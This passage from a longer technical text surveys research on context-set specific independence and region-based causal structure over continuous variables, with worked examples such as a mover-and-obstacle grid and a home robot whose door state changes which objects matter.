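In *On Discovery of Local Independence over Continuous Variables via Neural Contextual Decomposition*, Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) note that CSI as Boutilier and colleagues defined it, for a single assignment of values, suits continuous variables badly because almost no observations will have exactly those values. They replace the assignment with a context set, a region of joint values of a variable's parents. A variable Y has context-set specific independence from some of its parents if changing those parents never changes Y's distribution, as long as the other parents stay the same and the joint values stay in the region.

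In their example, X₁ and X₂ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and U is noise. Y equals X₁ + U if the product X₁·X₂ is below ½, and X₂ + U otherwise. When X₁ is below ½, which is half of the square of possible values, the product must also be below ½, so Y doesn't depend on X₂. Ordinary CSI can express this. Where the product is at least ½, about 15% of the square, Y depends only on X₂. CSI can't express this, because for every fixed value of X₂, some change in X₁ changes Y. Context sets can express both kinds of independence over the whole square, including the remaining 35%, where X₁ is at least ½ but the product is below ½.

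An intervention can easily move the system out of such a region. At X₁ = 0.9 and X₂ = 0.8 the product is 0.72, so Y is 0.8 plus noise and small changes in X₁ have no effect on it. If we lower X₁ to 0.5, the product falls to 0.4 and Y becomes 0.5 plus noise. Hwang and colleagues prove that adding a variable that records the region turns every context-set independence back into an ordinary CSI. But X₁ and X₂ determine this new variable, so nobody can hold it fixed while changing X₁ freely, as was also true of the "above freezing" variable in the mountain stream.

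The shape of a region also matters. Suppose Y doesn't depend on X₁ or X₂ when both are below ½, or when both are above ½, but is noisier in one case than in the other. If we treat these two squares as one region, we need to know which square we are in. We can work this out from either variable, so we can drop either one but not both. Hwang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can't arise in a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, provided that every combination of values has positive density. Someone who assembles a context from scattered pieces may therefore find more than one valid list of relevant variables.

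Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, use regions of the state space to decide what caused a particular event. Under existing definitions, if a robot pushes a block across a table, every other object in the room counts as a cause of the block's movement, since each could have been in the way. Their definition counts an object as a cause only if the current state lies in a region where the outcome depends on that object. They choose the regions so that as few variables as possible matter in as many states as possible.

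Their smallest example has a mover that advances one step unless an obstacle is directly ahead. The mover can be at positions 0 to 3 and the obstacle at 0 to 2, giving 12 states. When the mover is at 2 or 3, the obstacle can't block it, so ordinary CSI applies in those six states. When the mover is at 0, the obstacle's position can matter, so the arrow from the obstacle stays, even if the obstacle is at 2 and out of the way. The region "no obstacle directly ahead" covers ten of the 12 states, and the obstacle is a cause only in the other two. The rule that defines this region moves with the mover, much like the map for the glider.

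Finding regions in data is harder than defining them. Chuck and colleagues train one network to choose the relevant variables in each state and another to predict the outcome from those variables alone. Their method misidentified causes in 13% of cases in a simulated pushing task, compared with 22% for the best alternative. Without careful tuning, though, training can end with every variable labeled a cause, or none.

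In *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) learn a fixed number of regions, each with its own graph. Their example is a home robot for which only objects in the same room matter when the door is closed. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best-scoring division recovers the true regions if the method allows enough of them. One test used ten coloured nodes whose influence on each other changes when the first node is red. When the researchers added noise to two nodes that were irrelevant in this context, the method predicted the other nodes' colours with 66% accuracy, compared with 42% for their 2023 method, which infers a separate graph for each state. Both had scored about 90% in ordinary conditions. With six noisy nodes, the new method's accuracy fell to 49%, slightly above the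 46% of a method with a single graph.

Changes of structure can also help identify the variables themselves. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies how to recover hidden quantities, such as an object's mass, from recordings of how a system moves. If two quantities always affect the same things, a network may learn a mixture of them. But suppose mass and friction act together while an object slides, and mass and elasticity act together when it collides. Neither situation alone separates mass from its partner, but mass is the only quantity in both pairs. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a network with sparse enough connections then has to represent mass separately, although possibly on a different scale. One condition is that each situation covers more than a negligible share of the possible states, which an instantaneous collision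 in continuous time doesn't.

This is a good reason to look for contexts even when the aim is a single set of variables. This approach still depends on finding the regions. In *Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (November 2026), the test for dependence worked better when the researchers supplied the region where the dependence occurs. The paper leaves learning such regions from the data to future work.
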